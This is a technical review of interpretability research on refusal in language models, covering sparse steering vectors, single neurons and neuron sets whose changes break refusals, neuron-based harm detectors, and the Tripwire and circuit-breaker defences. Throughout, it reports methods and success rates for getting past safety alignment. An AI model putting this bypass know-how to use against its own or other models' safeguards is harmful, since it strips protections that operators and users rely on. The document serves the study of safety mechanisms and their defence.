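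They then set more and more of each vector's entries to zero, choosing which to keep by estimated causal effect, by size, or at random. The causal estimate measures how strongly each entry pushes the model's next-word scores from the original answer towards the steered one. With this ranking, they could zero about 85 percent of the entries in Gemma, 88 percent in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama and still keep most of the steering effect.

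The most extreme result came from testing Llama's difference-in-means vector on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The last column shows the share of ordinary requests the model refused when Cheng and colleagues added the vector instead.

| Coordinates kept | Harmful requests answered, kept by causal effect | Kept by size | Kept at random | Harmless requests refused, kept by causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
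| All 3,072 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| About 500 | 82% | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| About 120 | 83% | 76% | 28% | 97% |
| About 20 | 81% | 26% | 38% | 12% |
| 9 | 83% | 11% | 13% | 5% |

Keeping only nine coordinates reduced the vector's success by about 5 percent on this test set and about 11 percent on JailbreakBench. The other six vectors did much worse with 98.5 to 99.9 percent of their entries removed by the same ranking, getting answers to between 7 and 69 percent of the StrongREJECT requests.

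The last column makes it doubtful that these nine coordinates carry the whole refusal signal. If they did, adding them should still make the model refuse harmless requests, but it almost never does. Harmful requests may be closer to the refusal threshold than harmless ones, so that a smaller change is enough to alter the model's response. Changing the nine coordinates might also disrupt refusal even if they don't represent it. The nine-coordinate vector damaged Llama's other predictions more than the full vector did. Perplexity on ordinary text was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with the nine-coordinate one.

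Zeroing a random 40 percent of the entries made little difference across the vectors, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to redundancy. Deletion had especially little effect on Llama. With only a random 7 percent of the entries kept in the vector trained to make desired answers more probable, Llama still answered 75 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 88 percent with the full vector. A small set of coordinates can therefore break refusals even when it is chosen at random.

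### Do differently trained vectors rely on the same coordinates?

The three kinds of vector point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the coordinates kept after causal ranking overlapped more than chance would predict at every sparsity level. The vectors also acted through mostly the same connections in later layers. About a tenth of these connections reproduced most of a vector's effect, and the set found for one vector worked well for the others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that different training methods converge on the same small group of important coordinates.

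The shared connections are good evidence that later layers process the three vectors similarly. The overlap in coordinates adds less evidence than it seems to, because the coordinates are ranked by their effect per unit of change, which depends mainly on how later layers respond to each one. Those layers are the same for all three vectors. If they were perfectly linear, the ranking would be identical for any vector that pushed towards the same answers. The vectors are also not fully independent, because Cheng and colleagues trained the other two partly on answers generated with the difference-in-means vector.

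### Why the counts differ

Both studies tested Gemma 2 2B, which helps separate the effect of the ranking method from differences between models. When Cheng and colleagues ranked the difference-in-means entries by size, as Siu and colleagues did, 16 percent of the coordinates kept 88 percent of the effect on StrongREJECT. When they ranked the coordinates by total causal effect, 5 percent kept 87 percent. In this model, ranking by causal effect therefore took about a third as many coordinates to keep nearly the same effect.

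An entry's size is a poor guide to its effect on refusal because later layers weight coordinates differently. An entry of 4 with a weight of 0.1 changes the refusal score by 0.4, while an entry of 1 with a weight of 0.9 changes it by 0.9. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports a more extreme example in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The directions in which changing the steering vector affected behaviour most sharply held 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length, but steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the condition.

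Another cause is the difference between removing the refusal direction and adding it. Suppose a model refuses when the component along this direction is above 5, and a harmful request has a component of 8. Removing the direction can reduce the component to zero at most. If the direction's kept coordinates hold a share t of its squared length, the remaining component is 8(1 − t), and the model stops refusing once t reaches 0.375. In a random direction, the largest 8 percent of the coordinates hold that share.

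If someone instead subtracts a vector of length 16 along the same direction, the full vector overshoots and takes the component to −8. A sparse version leaves 8 − 16t, so t only has to exceed 0.19, and the largest 3 percent of coordinates are enough. The stronger the full vector is, the more of its coordinates can be removed before refusals return. A vector can therefore look very sparse because it was stronger than necessary, even if it isn't concentrated on particular axes.

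Siu and colleagues' figure of one half also depends on their decision to keep 95 percent of the squared length. In their tests, the effect declined slowly as they kept less, and fell sharply only below half. They didn't look for the smallest set of coordinates that would still break most refusals.

The studies differ even more in how much computation they altered than the percentages suggest. For a request and answer totalling 200 tokens, changing nine coordinates at one layer alters 1,800 numbers. Siu and colleagues' version for Gemma applied removal to about 1,175 coordinates in the output of each of 13 components. Over the same 200 tokens, that alters about three million numbers, if the mask limited which coordinates were changed and not just which were measured. The studies also used different layers, test requests and versions of the judge, so it isn't possible to work out exactly how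 much each difference contributed to the rest of the gap.

### Do the stream's axes mean anything?

All these counts assume that the axes of the residual stream are worth counting along, although in theory they are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether trained models treat them as arbitrary. If they did, the entries of an activation should follow a bell curve, which can be checked with the kurtosis:

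kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of the activation's entries and σ is their standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme entries great weight, so a few very large ones raise the kurtosis far above 3, the value for a normal distribution.

In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values, and the kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3, which showed that the extreme values lined up with the axes. The model didn't need this alignment, since rotating its weights after training barely changed its performance, and models trained with built-in random rotations learned just as well. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment was a side effect of training. They ruled out the rescaling step between layers as the cause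 and found strong evidence against rounding errors, which left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the leading candidate. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so it treats the axes differently from other directions.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed at about the bell-curve value throughout training with gradient descent. This is convincing evidence about the cause, though it comes from a very small model trained on children's stories.

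Unusually large values don't show that an axis carries meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether axes carry meaning in 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then rotated the activations randomly and matched them again. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models. The original axes also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, slightly better than random axes did, but the best possible rotation did far better than either. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

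*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) emphasises how free the choice of axes is. In 25 training runs of a small 12-layer model, each with one of 13 fixed rotations inserted into the residual stream, the models reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different random starting points also represented intermediate concepts along almost unrelated directions. These results are compatible with a weak preference for the axes, because training can tie some of a model's content to the coordinate system it happens to use even if the model could work equally well in many others.

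None of these experiments on axes tested refusal. They suggest that refusal might take somewhat fewer coordinates on the original axes than on rotated ones, but they give no reason to expect a large difference. This makes Llama's nine coordinates surprising. In a random direction with 3,072 coordinates, the nine largest account for only about 3 percent of the squared length. Either refusal in that model is unusually well aligned with a few axes, or the full vector was much stronger than it needed to be, or the nine changes work by disruption. Repeating the experiment in rotated coordinates would help tell these explanations apart.

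### Why neither count is a minimum

Siu and colleagues found their set of components with a greedy search, which starts with all the components, repeatedly removes the one whose removal has the least effect, and stops when removing any other would have too large an effect. Testing every possible set was impractical because Gemma has 27 upstream components, counting the embedding that starts the stream, which gives about 134 million sets. At one minute per test, checking them all would take 255 years.

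A greedy search that removes components one at a time can stop before it finds the smallest set that works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a small circuit whose components output 0 or 1. The circuit's answer is 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. Suppose the search has narrowed the circuit to three components. The first gives the right answer by itself, and the other two are identical, so they cancel each other out. Dropping any one of the three spoils the answer, so the search stops, even though dropping the identical pair together would leave a single component that works. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal, meaning that no single component can be removed, though a smaller set may still work.

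Redundancy makes the same problem likely in language models. At the start of Siu and colleagues' search, leaving out any single component made almost no difference because others compensated. As the search went on, they often had to choose between components that seemed equally dispensable. When they chose at random, each model kept a core of 8 to 12 components, but the rest of the set varied. In Phi-4-Mini, eight components appeared in all four versions of the set and nine others in only some. All the versions worked about equally well, and Siu and colleagues claim only that their sets are sufficient, not that they are the smallest possible.

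Neither study searched over combinations of coordinates. Both ranked the coordinates and cut the list at chosen points, which can miss better sets. Cheng and colleagues used two causal rankings of the same Llama vector. With nine coordinates from one ranking, the model answered 83 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 64 percent for the other, so the second ranking missed a better set of the same size. The first may have missed better ones too. The coordinates also kept their values from the original vector, and choosing new values might reduce the number needed.

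Finding the true minimum number of coordinates may be infeasible for a large model. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal ends a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method works for every network. A particular model could still be easier than the worst case. Until someone proves a lower limit for a given model, each published count shows only that this many coordinates were enough under that study's conditions.

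## How few neurons carry refusal, and can they serve as detectors?

The main weakness of counting coordinates is that the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Counting neurons avoids this problem and has also produced much smaller numbers. The estimated number of neurons needed to control refusal fell from about 5 percent of a model's neurons in 2024 to 50 neurons, and then one, in 2026. But the studies counted different things, and the single neuron had to change by a very large amount.

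### Why a neuron can be more specific than a coordinate

In the Llama and Qwen models that most of these studies use, the value of an MLP neuron is the product of two numbers:

hᵢ = φ(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Here x is a token's vector as it enters the feed-forward block, and gᵢ and uᵢ are two lists of neuron i's weights. The non-linear function φ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. The block then adds hᵢ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream.

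Suppose uᵢ · x is 2 for two requests, while gᵢ · x is 4 for the harmful one and −4 for the harmless one. The neuron's value is then about 7.9 for the harmful request and −0.1 for the harmless one, so it is close to zero unless the request is harmful. A coordinate of the residual stream usually mixes many signals from earlier layers and is rarely close to zero. It also depends on the choice of axes, while the neuron's value does not.

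This makes it possible for a neuron to have a specific meaning, but training doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides some encouraging general evidence. It traced how models compute their answers and found that explanations built from MLP neurons were as compact and accurate as those built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders.

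### What the shrinking estimates count

The figure of 5 percent comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested how many neurons are enough to make a model safe. For Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the researchers ran the versions from before and after safety training side by side, and overwrote neurons in the earlier version with values from the later one. Overwriting about 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6 percent of the total, recovered over 90 percent of the later version's safety. Overwriting the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. Breaking refusals could take far fewer neurons than restoring them.

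The 3 percent figure counts individual weights, which *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls neurons. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 3 percent is about 200 million weights. Removing the selected weights raised the attack success rate, measured by the absence of refusal phrases, from 0 to over 90 percent, with only a mild loss of ability. The figure of under 0.6 percent comes from *NeuroStrike* (2025), where removing an average of 0.4 percent of neurons raised the attack success rate from 12.1 to 76.9 percent.

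Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found even smaller sets of 48 to 130 neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. Each set was less than 0.01 percent of the total, although some of these neurons were entries of a block's output and so closer to coordinates. The researchers set each neuron to its average value on harmless requests instead of to zero. Refusals of harmful text requests fell by only 9 to 33 percentage points. Other neurons also compensated for the changed ones, so a single search would have missed part of the mechanism.

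More than one set of neurons can control refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse more by removing rows of their weight matrices, each of which computes one number in a layer's output. Two methods of choosing rows picked largely different ones, but removing either set made the models refuse requests involving hate and crime. Removing random rows from the same layers did not. Of all the methods compared, the one whose rankings changed least from one data sample to another was among the worst at finding rows that mattered, so consistency was a poor guide to which method to trust.

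### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

In April 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined a small set of neurons in more detail. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured refusal by the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its answer:

gap = (average score of refusal openings) − (average score of compliant openings)

Refusal openings include "I" and "Sorry", and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap predicts a refusal. In unmodified models from three families, the prediction matched the actual answer for 94 to 100 percent of harmful requests.

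Liu, Li and Wu used 16 harmful requests to select 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons, or 0.014 percent. Zeroing these neurons cut the gap by 64 percent, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Setting the selected neurons to the values they have when the model processes harmful requests made it refuse all six harmless requests in the test.

The effect carried over to 200 requests from HarmBench that had played no part in the selection:

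| Neurons set to zero | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 selected | −1.8% |
| 20 selected | −39.7% |
| 50 selected | −56.6% |
| 100 selected | −64.3% |
| 200 selected | −71.3% |
| 50 random | +0.2% |

Results for fewer than 20 neurons look unreliable. Ten neurons had almost no effect here but cut the gap by 56 percent in the paper's comparison with other ways of ranking neurons.

Liu, Li and Wu then compared the model's answers to 520 AdvBench requests with and without the 50 neurons. The type of answer changed for 80 percent of the requests. The most common change, in 296 cases (57 percent), was from a stock refusal to what they call engaging. In these answers, the model warned that the act was illegal and dangerous and described the legal consequences, instead of saying that it was unable to help. Another 96 answers became unclear. Only three became compliant, and all three contained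 disclaimers.

The gap compares only two lists of openings, so it can shrink without the model complying. Suppose "I" scores 20, "Sure" scores 10, and "Creating", which is on neither list, scores 15. The model starts with "I" and refuses. If an intervention lowers the score of "I" to 13.6, the gap falls from 10 to 3.6, a drop of 64 percent. But the model now starts with "Creating" and gives a warning, such as "Creating a bomb is illegal".

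Liu, Li and Wu conclude that the 50 neurons control only superficial stock refusals, and that the model's other safety behaviour is more robust. The model kept giving warnings even when they removed 500 neurons. They attribute the warnings to what the model learned before safety training, which is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it.

Their figure of three compliant answers is also less certain than it looks. In a shorter test on the original requests, they report that removing the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals (86 percent) into compliance. They don't explain the difference. The shorter test may have counted any answer without a refusal as compliance, in which case its result would agree well with the 80 percent of answers that changed in the larger test.

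Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one answer labelled "unclear", the altered model responded to a request for climate denial by beginning an article titled "The Climate Change Myth", which looks like the start of compliance. One of the three answers labelled compliant mostly says that the request is illegal and unethical. Counting every unclear answer as harmful would raise compliance from 0.6 percent to 19 percent, which is still much less than the fall in the gap might suggest.

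In other models, removing 50 neurons cut the gap by 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but removing even larger sets had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu, Li and Wu suggest that an extra rescaling step after each block protects refusal in Gemma 2. The result may also reflect a weakness in their method, since they report that its standard version picks out irrelevant neurons in models with this design. Their failure to find a small set in Gemma-2-9B is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Their method can miss more influential neurons even in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, another method found 50 neurons that cut the gap by 43 percent, compared with 30 percent for theirs.

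They also applied the method to seven other behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including choosing a language, recalling facts and writing code. Removing the selected neurons mattered only for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They suggest this is because safety training works against the model's earlier habits of complying and agreeing, and concentrates this opposition in a few neurons. If so, refusals may be fragile partly because they override a habit of complying that training leaves in place. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two of eight behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, in one model.

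### One neuron, changed by a large amount

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, Apple, May 2026) found that changing one MLP neuron undid most refusals in seven models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with an average success rate of 91.7 percent.

Changing one neuron was enough, but the size of the change was not tightly limited. The change pushed the neuron far outside its normal range at every token of the request and the answer. It was also dense in the residual stream, as changes to a neuron usually are. Changing one neuron by a large amount is much like steering at one layer with a long vector, so the result fits well with the evidence that one direction can control refusal.

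When Li, Zhang and colleagues kept neurons at values typical of harmless requests, changing dozens of them undid only a minority of refusals, so magnitude may matter a lot. The two studies used different models and definitions of a neuron, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that refusal does not normally depend on one neuron alone. Kazemi and colleagues also found three neurons in Qwen3-14B that were each sufficient.

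Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested were also very long but broke far fewer refusals. The output vectors of the neurons in the Apple study must therefore point in directions that matter for refusal.

The plain version of the change lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, by an average of 8.8 points. Llama-3.1-70B lost 18.2 points, which would exceed the 10 percent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for successful tampering, whatever the model's original score. But a refined version lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average and worked almost as well, so general damage to the models does not explain why they stopped refusing.

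Kazemi and colleagues also tried changing single coordinates of the residual stream. Changing the best coordinate undid 45 percent of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and 39 percent in Qwen3-8B. They attribute the neurons' larger effect to neurons forming a privileged basis, and the coordinates separated harmful from harmless requests much less clearly than the neurons. However, a neuron's output vector can point in any direction in the stream, whereas changing one coordinate only moves the stream along that coordinate's axis. The comparison does not separate the effect of this extra freedom from the effect of what the neurons represent.

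### The neurons existed before safety training

The neurons that control refusal in the Apple study seem to predate safety training. Kazemi and colleagues examined four of them in the base versions of Qwen3 models and found that they already largely separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In three of the four base models, the neuron responded to harmful words, such as "bomb". After safety training, it responded strongly at the end of the prompt, where the model's turn begins. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that training changed when the neuron responds and connected it to refusal.

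Weight comparisons support the same conclusion. Liu, Li and Wu compared Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after it learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The largest changes were all in the attention parts, and none were in the 50 neurons their method had picked out. They infer that training changed attention so that it sends safety signals through existing neurons.

Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that base models already contain neurons that safety training can use. They found that many of the neurons that matter for safety also matter for helpfulness. When they replaced the values of about 15,000 shared neurons in a safety-trained model with those from a helpfulness-trained model, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. If safety training reuses neurons with other functions, intervening on them is likely to have side effects.

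Base models are an imperfect baseline because their training text may have included warnings and refusals. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that the base models it tested refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful requests. Disabling circuits that held less than 1 percent of the parameters eliminated these refusals. By contrast, the base version of OLMo that Labunets studied hardly refused at all.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a path that starts at harm-detecting attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part), passes through the MLP neurons, and ends at other heads that produce the refusal. Disabling the neurons weakened the refusal-producing heads more than disabling the harm-detecting heads did.

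The term "refusal neuron" describes the effect of changing the neuron, not necessarily what it represents. Across 20,000 samples of ordinary text, four of the five Qwen3 neurons responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material. The neuron in Llama-3.1-70B responded to descriptions of organised crime. Some neurons responded in the opposite direction to content warnings and disclaimers. The neurons do more than detect particular words. The one in Llama-3.1-8B responded to a question about murdering someone but did not respond at the end of a prompt about a "murder of crows".

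### Reading the neurons to detect harmful requests

A neuron that responds to harmful requests can also flag them with almost no extra computation, because the model computes the neuron's value anyway. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with safe ones that sound harmful. They compared single neurons with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
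|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.950 | 0.848 | 0.969 |
| One neuron in Qwen3-32B | 0.770 | 0.842 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.834 | 0.949 | 0.975 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random safe one. For every 100 harmful requests in this test, the Llama neuron caught 95 and raised 17 false alarms, while Llama Guard caught 83 and raised four or five false alarms. Both classified 90.2 percent of all requests correctly.

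The Llama neuron therefore roughly matched the dedicated classifier, but it was the best case. The Qwen3-32B neuron did worse than Llama Guard on all three measures, and the smallest model's neuron had an AUROC of only 0.853. The neurons' recall and precision were also measured at the threshold that worked best, whereas an operator would have to choose a threshold in advance.

False alarms matter more because most real requests are harmless. Judging by the figures, the Llama neuron flagged about 14 percent of the safe requests in XSTest. If one request in 100 were harmful and the rest looked as harmful as XSTest's safe requests do, the neuron would raise about 14 false alarms for each harmful request it caught. Ordinary requests are easier to recognise as safe, so the real number should be lower.

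A few coordinates of the residual stream can also be enough to detect harmful requests. A small 2026 report on Falcon3-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, describes a detector that uses 36 of 38,912 coordinates. It classified 99.5 percent of 200 new requests correctly, the same as a detector that used every coordinate. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from two very different collections, which makes them easy to tell apart. The report also did not test prompts designed to fool the detector.

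None of the 36 coordinates needs to be very informative by itself. Combining n independent signals of equal strength multiplies their strength by √n, so 36 weak signals together are six times as strong as one. In the report, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were 4.4 standard deviations apart. Independent coordinates could produce this separation if the two groups differed by only 0.74 standard deviations on each, though the groups would then overlap heavily on any single coordinate. A small detector can therefore work even if the signal is spread over thousands of coordinates. It also shows only where the signal can be read, and changing those 36 coordinates might have little effect on refusals.

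Chen and colleagues tried a harder task, predicting whether a model's answer would be harmful before the model wrote any of it. A detector that read 1,500 neurons averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on sets of requests it had not been trained on.

Prompt attacks can also evade detectors that read activations. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that successful prompt attacks also weakened the internal features tied to refusal, by 73 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 40 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

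### Triggering refusals with Tripwire

If a few neurons can indicate that a request is harmful, a developer can also activate them deliberately. In *Tripwire* (August 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues used this idea to defend models against prompt attacks. They selected about 2,500 neurons in each model, or 5,000 in the largest, that responded to harmful requests but not to ordinary tasks. Holding these neurons at their average values for harmful requests makes the model refuse, however innocent the prompt looks.

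Tripwire comes in two versions. In the gated version, a simple classifier uses the selected neurons' activations to turn on the defence only when a request appears harmful. The always-on version writes the same change into the weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested both against four kinds of prompt attack and counted how often the models refused harmless questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

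| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, gated | Attack success, always on | Harmless questions refused, gated | Harmless questions refused, always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 17.5% |

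The gated version lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.5 to 5.3 percent. The always-on version stopped slightly more attacks, but it refused between one in eight and nearly one in three harmless questions.

Zhao, Li and colleagues compared their method for selecting neurons with an older one, keeping the defence on for every request. The older method generally needed several times as many neurons to stop a similar share of attacks, and it did more damage to the models' other abilities. Many more neurons respond differently to harmful and harmless requests than a developer can safely use to control refusal.

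The gated version depends on its classifier. Zhao, Li and colleagues correctly argue that no prompt can suppress the harm signal once the defence is active, but an attacker could try to fool the classifier so that the defence never activates. They report no attacks designed to do this, so the success rates of 2 percent or less apply only to attackers who don't target the classifier. The always-on version produces extra refusals, but its main advantage is that it has no classifier to fool.

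Like other detectors that read activations, Tripwire is mainly useful for hosted models, because someone with white-box access can undo either version.

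## Does representation rerouting protect refusals?

Tripwire makes a model more likely to refuse. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, is meant to make the model produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer when refusal fails. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train the model so that its internal states for harmful text move away from their original positions, while its states for other text stay where they were.

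### Two data sets and two losses

The first data set, the circuit-breaker set, contains harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. They discarded examples that closely resembled HarmBench requests, because they planned to test on HarmBench. The second, the retain set, contains text that the model should keep processing as before, mostly ordinary conversations.

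Because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused well, a harmful request might evoke the states behind a refusal instead of those behind a harmful answer. The researchers therefore included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that had prompted them. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

Let h be the original model's activation for some token, and h′ the activation of the model in training for the same token. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

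L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

On retain text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖₂

Suppose h = (3, 4) for a token of harmful text. Before training h′ is the same vector, so the cosine is 1.

| New activation h′ | Cosine with h | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
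| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The rerouting loss is at its minimum once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. It also doesn't depend on the activation's length, and Zou and colleagues observed that rerouted activations often became much longer. The retain loss penalizes changes in both direction and length. Moving a retain-set activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a loss of 1.41, and stretching it from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a loss of 5, although its direction stays the same.

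At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain

For Llama-3, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. The weight on rerouting falls from near 10 to 5, while the weight on retention rises from near 0 to 5. Halfway through, they are 7.5 and 2.5. Training therefore focuses on disrupting harmful states at first, then gradually places more weight on preserving all other states.

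Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32. They left the original weights frozen and trained low-rank adapters in layers 0 to 20. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

W′ = W + BA

The rank of BA is at most the number of columns in B, so each adapter can change a layer's computation in only a limited number of directions. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

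### Why it might work when refusal fails

Because ordinary refusal training acts mostly on an answer's first few tokens, it does not remove the internal states that produce the rest of a harmful answer. Representation rerouting penalises those states throughout the harmful text, so an attacker has to keep overcoming it for the whole answer.

Zou and colleagues illustrated this by giving Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer as if the model had already written it. While the rerouted model was still processing this opening, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's at layer 10 and beyond, but hardly changed at layer 5. In one example with Mistral-7B, the divergence began only after the model had started writing, and its output then became meaningless.

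Rerouting could still work after someone has suppressed the refusal direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models can still recognise harm when their refusal signal is weak, which would give the adapters a signal to respond to. But the training loss does not require the adapters to use a different signal from the one behind refusal. If rerouting and refusal depend on the same signal, a single intervention could disable both.

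The loss also doesn't require the model to lose any information. The change from (3, 4) to (4, −3) in the example above is a quarter turn, which makes every vector in the plane perpendicular to its original direction. This brings the rerouting loss to zero, yet turning the vectors back recovers them exactly. A low loss therefore shows only that the states have moved, although *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes the aim of rerouting as erasing all linearly encoded information about harmful text. The output may turn into nonsense simply because the layers after 20, which training leaves unchanged, still process the states as if the information were in its old place.

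*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further gaps. The loss neither keeps the new harmful states apart from harmless ones nor draws the harmful states together so that they all lead to a similar reply.

### The original results

In 2024, rerouting sharply reduced the share of HarmBench requests that two open models answered:

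| Test condition | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Opening of the answer supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings altered | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering against refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

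In the input-embedding attack, the attacker adds vectors of freely chosen numbers to the prompt instead of real tokens. The steering attack is closer to the experiments on refusal directions, because it adds a fixed vector at each of several layers. It broke 91 percent of the original Llama model's refusals but got the rerouted model to answer only 9 percent of requests. But Zou and colleagues used one steering strength per model, so an attacker who tuned the strength against the rerouted model might have done better.

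They also attacked a model that accepts images, changing each colour value by at most an eighth of its range. Rerouting lowered the model's compliance with 133 harmful prompts from 91 to 14 percent. This is encouraging for defending against attacks through images, the route that Fort pointed out.

The models kept nearly all their measured ability. Llama-3's average on six standard tests went from 68.8 to 68.3, and its conversation score from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. But the share of harmless requests from real users that Llama-3 declined rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. For Mistral, it rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent.

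Protection depended heavily on the training data. Adding examples that got past Llama-3's refusals lowered the average attack success rate across six tests from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6 percent, but reduced the conversation score to 7.7. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was best for categories close to the training data. Protection from training on narrow categories such as cybercrime carried over less well than protection from training on broad ones such as illegal activities.

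A simpler defence came fairly close to rerouting. Using the same data, the researchers trained a small network to read the model's activations at every token of an answer and stop the answer if it looked harmful. Across five test conditions, this lowered Llama-3's average compliance from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for rerouting. Much of rerouting's benefit may therefore come from harmful states being easy to recognise. Rerouting has the practical advantage of being built into the weights, whereas anyone running an open model can leave out a separate detector. The attackers in this comparison did not know about the detector, which made their attacks easier to stop.

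### The 2024 re-evaluation

The released Mistral and Llama models are less robust to altered input embeddings than they first appeared. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised the success rate of such attacks from 15.7 to 100 percent against the Mistral model and from 9.6 to 100 percent against the Llama model.

They add that this is an extreme test. The attacker can set the added vectors to any values, which is unrealistic for a hosted model and matters mainly for open ones. Three models without rerouting also failed on every request. The result refutes the original claim of high robustness to this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that rerouting is useless against weaker attacks. A test that counts changed coordinates without limiting the size of each change is extreme in the same way.

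Judging whether an attack succeeded is also unusually hard, because rerouted models tend to start an answer and then lapse into nonsense. Simko and colleagues attacked the released Llama model's input embeddings on 41 requests, made six attempts at each, and kept the most harmful result.

| Model | Success by HarmBench classifier | Success by StrongREJECT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% | 90% |
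| Rerouted | 90% | 29% |
| Trained with their own loss | 66% | 12% |

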